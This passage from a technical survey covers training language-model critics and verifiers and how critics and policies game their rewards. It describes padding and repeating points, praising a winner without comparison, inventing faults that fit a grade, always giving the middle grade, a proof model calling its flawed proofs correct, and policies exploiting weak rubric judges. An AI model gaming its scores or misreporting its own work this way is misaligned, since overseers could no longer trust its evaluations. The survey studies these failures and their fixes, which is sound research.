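3. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The ratings cover whether a critique catches the inserted bug, misses other serious problems, or includes invented or trivial ones, and how helpful it is overall.
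4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trains the critic to score well on it.

The inserted bug gives the contractors something specific to look for. Without it, they may prefer a critique for its style, or overlook a serious bug that all the critiques missed. Contractors agreed with each other less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code did much worse in tests scored by GPT-4.

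Contractors preferred the models' critiques to those of other contractors more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own mistakes. The second result is more relevant because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' lower scores mainly to their shorter reviews, and accept that some people could probably outperform the models.

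### Bugs caught and problems invented

A critic that lists more problems catches more bugs, but it also reports more problems that are trivial or don't exist. CriticGPT uses a search procedure to adjust this balance. The search makes the critic start a new quotation from the code, samples four ways to continue, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It repeats this from both survivors until it has completed four rounds and produced 28 critiques. The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

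reward model's score + b × number of comments

Suppose one critique makes two comments and scores 1.0, while another makes five and scores 0.4. If b is 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the short critique wins. If b is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins. Developers can therefore adjust b to favor shorter or longer critiques without retraining the critic. The standard version of CriticGPT makes four comments on average.

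The trade-off between finding more mistakes and inventing fewer problems remained at every setting. Without the search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims but could miss more of ChatGPT's natural mistakes than an untrained ChatGPT critic. People working alone invented the fewest problems but wrote less complete reviews. Contractors achieved the best compromise when they started with CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with. Their reviews were about as complete as the critic's and contained fewer invented problems.

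McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have to collect labels and train a policy separately at each setting, which they consider too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better policies, but note that a critic could introduce consistent biases into the labels.

CriticGPT also found problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the response with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only responses that CriticGPT objected to. Some contractors may also have trusted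 the critiques too readily.

### Code that passes its tests after revision

When the reader is a model, the process can run without people. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* does this for programming problems with a method called CTRL. A fixed model writes a program. The critic analyses it, suggests changes and judges whether it is correct, and the fixed model then revises it. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Once trained, the critic doesn't need test results.

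Few critiques lead to a successful revision at first, so training begins with imitation. An untrained model writes example critiques using a hint based on the test results. If the program passed, the hint is to praise it briefly. If it failed completely, the hint is to recommend starting over. Otherwise, the hint includes the exact error. The critic then learns to write these critiques without the hint.

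This first stage made the critic better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, raising its F1 score from 61% to 69%, but programs revised using its critiques passed no more often than those revised using the untrained critic's. The second stage, GRPO with the revision reward, raised the pass rate from 8.4% to 11.8% but the F1 score by only half a point.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems. The critic and one of the two revisers are versions of the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

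| Critic | Qwen revises once | Qwen revises five times | GPT-4o revises once | GPT-4o revises five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.9 | – | 20.6 | – |
| Untrained Qwen | 8.4 | 9.2 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.7 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 20.6 |
| CTRL | 11.8 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 25.5 |

The headline gain of 106% compares CTRL's score of 16.2 with the first attempt. A fairer comparison is with the untrained critic, which had the same reviser and the same number of revisions. CTRL beats it by seven points, partly because Qwen broke fewer correct programs when guided by CTRL. After five revisions, Qwen had broken about 11% of the initially correct programs with CTRL, compared with about 31% with the untrained critic. With a single revision, CTRL also matched an untrained critic that could see the test results.

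Training the critic didn't always help. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, GPT-4o solved 35.4% of the problems after one revision guided by the untrained critic, but 33.4% with CTRL. When Qwen revised its own programs there with CTRL's guidance, more of them passed, but the share that ran out of time rose from 10.5% to 16.6%.

### Critics that approve or object too often

Improving the revised answer doesn't necessarily teach a critic to recognise a wrong one. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied this on maths problems, where a program can check the answer before and after revision. They first tried three rewards based on revision:

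- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise
- the change in correctness, which is +1 for a repaired answer, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 for no change
- 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for one that stays right, and 0 otherwise

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. Its criticism seldom led the policy to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it also led the policy to correct few wrong answers. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so the policy corrected more wrong answers but also changed more right answers to wrong ones. With each reward, the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other.

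In an invented example, half of all answers are right and the critic can't tell which. The policy changes nothing if the critic approves everything, but if the critic objects to everything, the policy repairs 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 40% of the right ones.

| Reward | Average if it always approves | Average if it always objects |
|---|---|---|
| Revised answer is right | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Change in correctness | 0.00 | −0.05 |
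| Repairs earn 1, unspoiled answers earn 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The first two rewards favour a critic that always approves, and the third favours one that always objects. A critic that could judge the answers would do better than either, but always approving or always objecting is easier to learn.

Xi and colleagues therefore train the critic's judgment first. In the first stage, it earns 1 for correctly judging whether the original answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward is

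reward = (1 if the revised answer is right) + β₁ × (1 if the critic judged the original correctly)

and a KL penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter policy and a critic of the same size. "Solved" is the percentage of answers that are right after revision, and "judged" is the percentage of original answers that the critic judged correctly.

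| Critic | MATH solved | MATH judged | GSM8K solved | GSM8K judged | AQuA solved | AQuA judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – | 63.4 | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 | 59.5 | 68.7 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 65.8 | 78.1 |

The paper's main figure is an average gain of 9.0 points over using no critic and no revision, but the average gain over CTRL is 3.9 points. The improvement in judgment is much larger, at almost 14 points on MATH.

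The order of the stages seems to matter less than whether judgment is rewarded at all. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method solved 48.6% of the MATH problems. Skipping the first stage lowered this to 47.6%, and removing the judgment reward and the KL penalty from the second stage lowered it to 47.3%. CTRL scored 46.1%.

Better judgment by the critic doesn't guarantee that a stronger policy will improve. When the 7-billion-parameter critic critiqued a 72-billion-parameter policy's answers on MATH-500, it judged 89.2% of them correctly, but the policy's score rose only from 79.1% to 80.3%. A critic may detect that an answer is wrong without being able to supply useful information that the policy lacks.

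Both methods need a way to check the answer during training. For summaries of news articles, Xi and colleagues replaced the answer key with scores from Skywork, a scalar reward model. The critic's average error in predicting those scores fell from 2.8 to 1.0 on a ten-point scale, and Skywork also rated the revised summaries higher. However, Skywork supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so the critic may have learned to reproduce Skywork's scoring, including any flaws in it.

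### Three rewards for critics of open-ended writing

A short story has no answer key. In August 2026, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, compared three ways to reward a critic of creative writing and research reports. Their critic and policy both started as Qwen3-8B, and the policy revised its own responses. A larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the rewards:

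- **Critique quality.** The judge reads the request, the response and the critique, and rates the critique on six qualities, such as whether it is specific and whether it describes the response accurately. It doesn't see the revision.
- **Revision gain.** The judge compares the original response with the revised one without seeing the critique. The reward is 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse.
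- **Joint score.** The judge reads everything. It rates whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the policy followed the advice, whether that aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the request. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. The paper calls this TAIScore.

The quality reward can favour advice that the policy cannot carry out. In one example, the policy had written a martial-arts story. An 8-billion-parameter critic asked for a few local changes, such as adding a former rival, and the policy made most of them. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, the rival's role, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The judge rated the larger critic's critique at 9.0 and the smaller critic's at 8.3, but it rated how well the policy followed them at 3.5 for the larger critic and 8.8 for the smaller.

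Kim and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the problem, and the average effect was much weaker. Over 1,000 prompts, this policy followed the larger critic's advice less closely by 0.2 points out of ten, yet its revisions improved by 0.1 points more. Keeping the critique the same but replacing the reviser with a 32-billion-parameter model had a larger effect. The revisions followed the advice more closely by 1.0 point and improved by 0.3 points more.

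The researchers tested each critic in two ways on WritingBench, where the policy's original responses scored 72.3. First, they scored the revisions directly. Then they used DPO to train the policy on pairs in which a separate judge preferred the revision to the original, so that the policy would learn to write the better version on the first attempt.

| Critic | Revised responses | Policy after training |
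|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| Critique quality | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Revision gain | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| Joint score | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| Joint score, with critic and policy trained in turns | – | 76.7 |

The joint score did best, but it led the revision-gain reward by only 0.7 points in the first test and 0.3 in the second. Scores varied by about 0.1 when the researchers sampled new responses from the same trained policy, but that excludes variation between training runs, which could be larger. On HelloBench's open-ended questions, the differences between the critics were smaller than the standard deviations.

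Three university students also compared responses to 50 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the policy trained with the joint-score critic on 35 prompts and the one that learned from the untrained GPT-OSS critic on 7. They preferred responses from training in turns to those from training once by 36 prompts to 5. They didn't compare the three rewards, so the human evidence supports training the critic and updating it, but doesn't show that the joint score is the best reward for the critic.

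Training the critic for the policy that will use its critiques may matter as much as the choice of reward. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached 75.1 with the joint-score critic when that critic had been trained with a smaller Qwen policy, compared with 75.6 with a revision-gain critic trained for the 8-billion-parameter policy itself.

### Is the reviser doing the work?

RM-NLHF's revision test did not rule out the possibility that a capable policy may improve a response on a second attempt whatever the critique says. Kim and colleagues tested for this by changing only the feedback and keeping the original responses, the policy and the revision instructions the same.

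| Feedback | Gain on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the response | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every response | +1.01 |
| Joint-score critic's critique of a different response | +0.55 |
| Untrained GPT-OSS-120B's critique | +1.49 |
| Joint-score critic's critique of this response | +2.78 |

About a third of the best critic's gain came from revision alone, and its critiques added about 1.8 points. Critiques from the untrained GPT-OSS critic added only 0.5. Revising with a critique of the wrong response worked less well than revising with no critique, which is further evidence that the critiques' content affected the revisions.

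The test of the trained policies lacks a similar control. The researchers didn't train a policy on revisions made without a critique, so training the policy on its own unaided revisions might have produced some of the rise from 72.3 to about 76.

The confound does less harm during training. GRPO compares critiques of the same response, and the same policy carries out every revision, so a strong reviser raises the whole group's average without giving any critique an advantage. Luck can still distort the rewards. If a reviser succeeds half the time regardless of the critique, two of four critiques might earn 1 and the others 0. The formula would then give the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1, although all four were equally useful. These errors should cancel out over many examples, but they slow learning.

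CTRL's comparison with an untrained critic controls for the number of attempts, but not for how much of the program the reviser rewrites. Revisions made with CTRL's critiques had an average similarity to the original programs of 0.31, compared with 0.48 for self-critique. Some of the benefit may therefore come from prompting the reviser to start again. A control critic that always says "try a different algorithm" would help to settle this.

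The problem is harder to avoid when one model is both critic and reviser, as in *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The model learns by imitation to write a score, a reason, a suggestion and a revised answer for one criterion at a time. The 7-billion-parameter model improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse. But it had already improved 69.5% before this training, and a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model without this training improved 73.8%. GPT-5 wrote the training examples and also judged the results, so the judgements may favour revisions in its own style.

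There is some evidence that the written criticism helped. A 4-billion-parameter version improved 73.5% of answers, compared with 62.4% when Du and colleagues trained it to write only the revision. Longer reasoning may again explain some of that difference.

### Paying the critic for confirmed faults

Another way to avoid the confound is to remove the reviser. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to name one likely false claim in a response, and an outside check then determines whether the claim is false. If it is, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the policy receives 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. For code, the critic proposes a test case that the program may fail.

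The method rests on the fact that a response is completely correct only if its weakest part is correct:

policy's reward = smallest value of R(response, c) over all possible checks c

R is 1 if the response passes a check and 0 if it fails. Running every check on a biography takes a lot of work, and a program has too many possible inputs to test them all. The critic's task is to find a check that fails. If one of 30 facts in a biography is false, a random check finds it one time in 30, while a perfect critic finds it every time.

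Wu and colleagues used RLAC to train an 8-billion-parameter policy to write eight-sentence biographies, with facts checked against Wikipedia. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. On code, RLAC raised the average score across several benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while a method that ran all the available tests reached 55.9.

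The policy can also earn this reward by saying less, since a biography with fewer facts gives the critic less to criticize. In an experiment with a smaller policy, the researchers compared a critic that kept training with one they froze at the start. The policy trained with the frozen critic was slightly more accurate (82.5% against 81.7%), but it gave only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 for the other policy and 19.6 before training.

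Freezing the critic also made it less effective as the policy changed. In the code experiment, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the critic that kept training stayed above 39%. This had little effect on the policy, which scored 92.1% on HumanEval with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the other, a difference of two problems out of 164.

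Unlike CriticGPT's style of listing objections, RLAC gives the critic no credit for an invented fault. But it rewards every real fault equally, so the critic gets as much credit for finding a wrong middle name as for finding a false accusation of a crime, and it has no incentive to explain how to correct either. RLAC also depends completely on the outside check. When Wu and colleagues replaced the check's results with random ones, the policy's accuracy fell slightly below its starting level. When no program or encyclopedia can confirm a fault, another model has to check it, which is called meta-verification.

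## How do critics game the rules that score them?

A critic in training can raise its reward without judging better by exploiting flaws in the formula or model that scores its critiques. Developers have described several such exploits, usually in a few lines about a training run that went wrong. Other weaknesses are still only predictions based on the scoring formulas.

### Listing more points, then repeating them

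RM-NLHF (Wang et al.) reports that one of the two exploits it found came from rewarding the critic for recall, the share of the points in a human comment that the critique also makes. The critic learned to list more and more points. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark scores fell.

Suppose a human comment makes four points. A critique with four claims, two of which match, has a recall of 0.5. A critique with 20 claims might match all four points and reach a recall of 1.0, even if the other 16 claims are trivial or false. The F1 score also takes the number of claims into account:

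F1 = 2 × matches / (claims + human points)

The short critique scores 4/8, or 0.5, and the padded one scores 8/24, or 0.33, so the team switched from recall to F1.

Before training, recall looked like a good choice of reward. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared all the points in the 49 hand-labelled critiques with the human comments, recall agreed with the labels 93.9% of the time and F1 85.7%. The difference is four critiques and may be chance. But nobody had written those critiques to maximise recall, so the test could not show whether recall would stay accurate once a critic was trained to maximise it.

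The other exploit appeared late in long training runs that used F1 and the scalar meta-critic. The critic repeated the same points, and its critiques became excessively long. The reward for reasons rose to implausible levels while the verdicts became less accurate.

The F1 formula shouldn't reward repetition, because a repeated point adds a claim without adding a match. The RM-NLHF paper doesn't explain why repetition was rewarded, but a language model counts the matches, and it may have counted each copy separately. If the human critique has four points and the model's critique makes one of them once, it should score 2 / 5, or 0.4. If it makes that point four times and every copy counts as a match, it scores 1.0. The meta-critic, which predicts the reward where there is no human comment, could have made a similar mistake.

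RM-NLHF changed the instructions for the matching model, which now checks for repeated points first and gives the whole critique a score of 0 if it finds any. The paper gives no figures for either exploit, so it isn't clear how far the benchmark scores fell or how many critiques contained repetitions.

The final version of the reward gives a bonus only if the F1 score is above 0.5, so neither the short critique nor the padded one would earn it. The threshold still leaves some room for padding. A critique that matches all four human points can make 11 claims and score 8 / 15, or 0.53, so it earns the bonus despite seven unsupported claims. The rule is much stricter when the human comment identifies a fatal error. The matching model then counts that error as the only human point, and a critique that finds it can make only one other important claim and still earn the bonus.

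### Praising the winner

Wang and colleagues at Qwen studied how an outcome reward affects a critic's reasons. They had DeepSeek-R1 check each reason for seven flaws, such as discussing only style, making a claim nobody could verify, or praising one response without comparing it to the other.

Training with the outcome reward raised the share of the critic's reasons that were one-sided praise from 17.8% to 62.0%. In the ice example, such a critic might choose Response B because it is "clear and well written", without mentioning the word limit or Response A. The Qwen team suggests that the critic often picks a winner first and then praises it. DeepSeek-GRM's hinted judgments, which also started from the answer, sometimes contained shortcuts.

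Padding directly raised the critic's reward, whereas one-sided praise earns about the same as a careful comparison. The Qwen team trained one critic on the outcome reward alone and another that was also rewarded for its reasons. Their verdict rewards were almost identical, but the outcome-only critic's score for reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below the other's. According to the team, careful checking is only weakly connected to the verdict reward, so the critic drops it in favour of easier cues that work about as well.

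When the reward also covered reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. Some of this improvement may be in form only, because the reference reasons came from a process that removed vague remarks, so the critic learned to write specific comparisons. The seven flaws don't include inaccuracy, so a critique that says Response A has 34 words when it has 30 would probably pass, since the claim is specific, relevant and easy to check. The critic's better results on JudgeBench are stronger evidence that it also checked the responses more carefully.

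Rewarding only the reasons creates the opposite problem. Because the reward doesn't depend on the verdict, the verdict can fail to match the reasons, which is the mismatch the Qwen team found.

### Inventing faults in proofs

A critic can also reach the right verdict on a mathematical proof for a bad reason. A program can compare a final number with an answer key, but it can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a critic for such proofs, called a verifier.

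The researchers, at DeepSeek, collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a language model write solutions. Mathematicians graded a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one received 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives a grade. Its reward was

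reward = (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0) × (1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|)

Suppose a proof omits a minor case in its fourth step, and a mathematician scores it 0.5. The verifier misses the omission, reports an algebra mistake in the second step that doesn't exist, and also scores the proof 0.5. Because the scores match, the verifier earns the full reward of 1, and training reinforces the false report.

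Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability. It mainly affects flawed proofs, because a verifier that invents a fault in a perfect proof would normally give it a lower grade and so earn a lower reward. They don't report how often the verifier invented faults. CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist, but contractors could rate its critiques lower for doing so, whereas this formula has no term for invented faults.

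### A second model to check the faults

The repair was a meta-critic, which Shao and colleagues call a meta-verifier. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the grade. The researchers built it in three steps:

1. Mathematicians read the verifier's analyses and rated their quality as 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The meta-verifier learned through reinforcement learning to review an analysis and predict the mathematicians' rating.
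3. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating and continued training.

The new reward was therefore

reward = format × accuracy of the grade × quality of the analysis

In the example above, the meta-verifier should find no algebra mistake in the second step and rate the analysis 0. The verifier then receives no reward, although its grade is right.

On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's grades stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier had also supplied the training reward, so some of the increase could reflect analyses that satisfied it better without being more truthful. New ratings by mathematicians would help show how much of the increase came from more truthful analyses.

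Accuracy did not change here, so the benefit was apparently limited to the explanations. When the Qwen team rewarded its critic's reasons, the verdicts improved as well. Better explanations are still useful, because a false fault report could lead someone to rewrite a correct step.

Shao and colleagues found a related problem in the model that writes the proofs. When they asked it to write a proof and judge it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. They trained it with a reward that also covers this self-assessment:

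reward = format × (0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the self-assessment)

The verifier grades both the proof and the model's assessment of it. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model accurately describes what is wrong with it, and nothing if the model claims it is perfect. A proof that deserves 0.5 earns 0.62 with an accurate self-assessment and at most 0.50 with a false claim of perfection. Admitting a known fault therefore always earns more than hiding it, and fixing the fault earns even more. The incentive fails when the verifier misses the fault, because the proof and the false claim could then both receive full marks.

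Mathematicians checked the final system's best proofs for several competitions. They found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave the system 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The system chose these proofs through an extensive search, analyzing each candidate up to 64 times. The results suggest the verifier was good enough to guide the search, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

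### Exploits that the formulas allow

Some weaknesses in a scoring rule are easier to find with arithmetic than in a training log. The Qwen team anticipated one in its measure of rationale consistency, which matches reasons one to one so that a broad reason can't earn credit for several human reasons.

Critics can also exploit the average precision in the team's training reward, because it ignores everything after the last match. Suppose there are four human reasons, and the critic's first and third reasons match two of them, for a score of 0.42. If the critic adds nine more reasons and only the last one matches a third human reason, the score rises by (3 / 12) / 4, or about 0.06. If none of the nine match, the score stays the same. Extra reasons at the end can therefore raise the score but never lower it. The benchmark's fixed number of reasons would prevent this, but the Qwen team did not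 apply that limit during training.

The reward in *EnGRICH* has a larger loophole, because claims outside the checklist don't affect the score. A critique that correctly covers all four points on a checklist and adds 16 invented faults still gets a perfect 1.0, whereas the ordinary F1 formula would give it 0.33.

This exploit is inferred from the formula, and the reported results give some evidence against it. The critiques were about as long as those of critics trained with other methods, though invented faults could replace sound remarks without adding length. The F1 scores are better evidence. The quality bonus raised the Gemma critic's F1 agreement with human comments from 15.0% to 19.4%, and heavy padding would have lowered that score because F1 does count unmatched claims. However, EnGRICH trained for only one pass over its data, and the repetition in RM-NLHF appeared late in long runs.

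EnGRICH does penalise false statements about points on the checklist, but a critic can still gain by guessing. Suppose a critique covers two of three points correctly and omits the third. Its quality score is 4 / 5, or 0.80. If the critic guesses at the third point, the score rises to 1.0 when the guess is right and falls to 0.67 when it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises the score on average whenever the critic has more than a 40% chance of being right.

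The reward for grading proofs also allows a safe guess. A verifier that gives every proof 0.5 is never more than half a point from the expert's grade, so it never earns less than 0.5 for accuracy. If the grades 0, 0.5 and 1 were equally common, this strategy would earn an average of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for always giving 0 or always giving 1. The meta-verifier should make this strategy less attractive, because the verifier has to justify each grade.

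The table separates the exploits that researchers observed in training from those that they or the calculations above predict.

| What earns the reward | Exploit | Evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict only | Praise the winner without a comparison | Observed by the Qwen team | Reward the reasons too |
| Matching reasons only | Give a verdict that doesn't follow from the reasons | Observed by the Qwen team | Require the right verdict |
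| Recall of human points | List ever more points | Observed in RM-NLHF | Use F1 |
| F1 or a meta-critic's prediction | Repeat the same points | Observed in RM-NLHF | Check for repetition first |
| Successful revision | Approve or object too often | Observed in Critique-RL | Reward the critic's judgment too |
| Accurate grade for a proof | Invent faults that fit the grade | Identified by Shao and colleagues, with no rate reported | Add a meta-critic |
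| Matches with no limit on reuse | Match several human points with one broad reason | Predicted by the Qwen team | Match one to one |
| Average precision | Add reasons after the last match | Predicted from the formula | Limit the number of reasons |
| Correct checklist points | Add invented faults outside the checklist | Predicted from the formula | Check the other claims too |
| Partial credit for a close grade | Always give the middle grade | Predicted from the formula | Require a sound justification |

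### Do the repairs work?

If a critic is rewarded for its reasons only when its verdict is right, it can't earn credit for a plausible critique that ends in the wrong choice. EnGRICH adopted this rule to avoid reward hacking. RM-NLHF compared critics trained with and without the rule. At first, both matched the human comments about equally well, but the critic trained without it later stopped improving and sometimes got worse.

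Withholding the whole reward when the verdict is wrong can't by itself stop a critic from padding, repeating or partly inventing its critique, because such a critique can still end in the right verdict, especially when there are only two choices. It does limit the damage, since a critic that neglects the comparison to earn its bonus will lose the whole reward more often.

One-to-one matching solves the problem it was designed for, provided the matching model recognises equivalent reasons. But each extra reason gives the critic another chance of a match, so the rule also needs a limit on the number of reasons or a penalty for unmatched ones, such as the one F1 applies.

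The repetition check is narrower still. It depends on a language model detecting that two passages make the same point, so a critic might get around it by rewording the repeated point. The check could also be too strict, giving a score of 0 to a sound critique that states its main objection and returns to it in the conclusion.

A meta-critic can respond to a wider range of faults than a fixed formula, but a critic can learn to exploit the meta-critic's mistakes. To test how far it could rely on a meta-critic, the RM-NLHF team set aside the human comments for half of its training comparisons and compared several ways of calculating the reward. One version used the meta-critic's prediction as the entire reward for those comparisons, with no separate check of the verdict.

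The result depended on the model. With this version, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen critic averaged 55.8% over seven benchmarks, slightly above the 55.5% it averaged with the usual method, which also checks the verdict. The 8-billion-parameter Llama critic averaged 61.4%, compared with 63.6% with the usual method. On RewardBench 2, the Llama critic scored 35.6% with this version and 52.0% with the usual method, while the model had scored 41.0% before any of this training. It is unclear from these results whether the Llama critic exploited the meta-critic or learned from inaccurate predictions. Either way, they are a good reason to keep checking the verdict directly.

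Updating the meta-critic as the critic changes should make the meta-critic's mistakes harder to exploit, but faster updates aren't always better. The Qwen critic's average fell from 55.5% to 54.1% with a higher learning rate and two passes of meta-critic training on each round of data.

In EnGRICH, the checklist writer could also game its reward. If it earned credit for the critic's second attempts, it could learn to put hints about the right verdict into the checklist. EnGRICH therefore rewards the writer only for how well its checklists rank the original critiques, which the critic wrote without seeing the checklists.

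### What checks the meta-critic?

DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier was trained like the first verifier, with rewards for the right format and an accurate rating, so it too can earn the full reward by correctly giving an analysis a low rating for an invented reason. This does less harm than it did with the verifier, because only the meta-verifier's rating enters the verifier's reward. But a meta-verifier that invents reasons could still give wrong ratings when the verifier's style changes.

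At first, the mathematicians' ratings kept the meta-verifier tied to human judgment. Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a fault. An analysis counts as valid if most reviews confirm its findings. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest grade, the proof receives that grade, and if no analysis contains a confirmed fault, it receives 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

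This procedure assumes that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. A reader told that the fourth step omits a case knows where to look. Repeated reviews also filter out random mistakes. If an invented fault had a 20% chance of passing one review, it would have about a 6% chance of winning a majority of five independent reviews.

But the reviews come from the same model, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the model misunderstands a theorem, most of the reviews may confirm the same false objection. A fault that every analysis misses may be worse, because the proof then receives a perfect grade and becomes a training example for the next verifier. Over repeated rounds, verifiers could become more likely to miss such faults. In the last two rounds, automated labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement with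 experts, but give no figure.

The final verifier also learned to do the meta-verifier's job, so it can review its own analyses without a separate model. But it probably makes many of the same errors in both roles.

RM-NLHF stays closer to human judgment because its meta-critic keeps learning from comparisons that have human comments. However, GPT-5-mini's matching is imperfect, and RM-NLHF acknowledges that errors in this signal made training less stable. EnGRICH keeps its verifier fixed while the critic trains and reports that the verifier remained accurate, but another language model, GPT-5.5, judged that accuracy.

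Experts could test for gaming directly by rating critiques from several stages of training without knowing which stage each came from. If the meta-critic's ratings kept rising while the experts' ratings stayed level or fell, the critic would probably be exploiting the meta-critic. The experts would need to check every claim in each critique, including those that match nothing on a reference list, because padding and invented faults can go unnoticed among them.

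## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a critic?

A policy can exploit the critic it is trained against, just as a critic can exploit the rules that score it. If the critic's mistakes follow a pattern, the policy can learn that pattern instead of how to write better responses.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied two ways that training against a checklist can reward poor responses. The judge may credit items that a response doesn't meet, or the checklist may omit something important, so that a poor response scores well even when the judge makes no mistakes.

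### Credit for items that a response doesn't meet

The Scale AI researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The reward was the weighted share of checklist items that a judge marked as met. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three more capable models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses with the same checklists, but the policy never trained on the panel's grades. On responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical items and 75.8% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. When GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel, it was usually too generous. In science, it credited an item that the panel rejected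 in about 20% of its decisions and rejected one that the panel credited in only 4%.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items for which the policy had just gained credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted items and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

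| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, medical policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

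The weak judge's rates were already high at the first measurement, so part of each figure reflects ordinary judging errors that the policy had not learned to cause. The rate can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements to make, leaving mostly errors among the judge's new credits.

The panel's scores give clearer evidence of harm. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, which has its own checklists, the same policy rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of the gain. (The paper reports a quarter, which doesn't match its own table.) The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Even the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, finished well above where it started.

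Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 53,447 wrong credits. In 36% of cases, the item had several parts and the response met only some. If an item in the ice example required a response to name the cause and describe the molecular lattice, for instance, a judge might wrongly credit a response that only named the cause. In another 35%, the judge credited something the response implied but didn't state, or accepted a claim without the explanation the item required. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related but different statement.

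GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting multi-part items, as recursive rubric decomposition does with coarse items, might therefore help with either judge.

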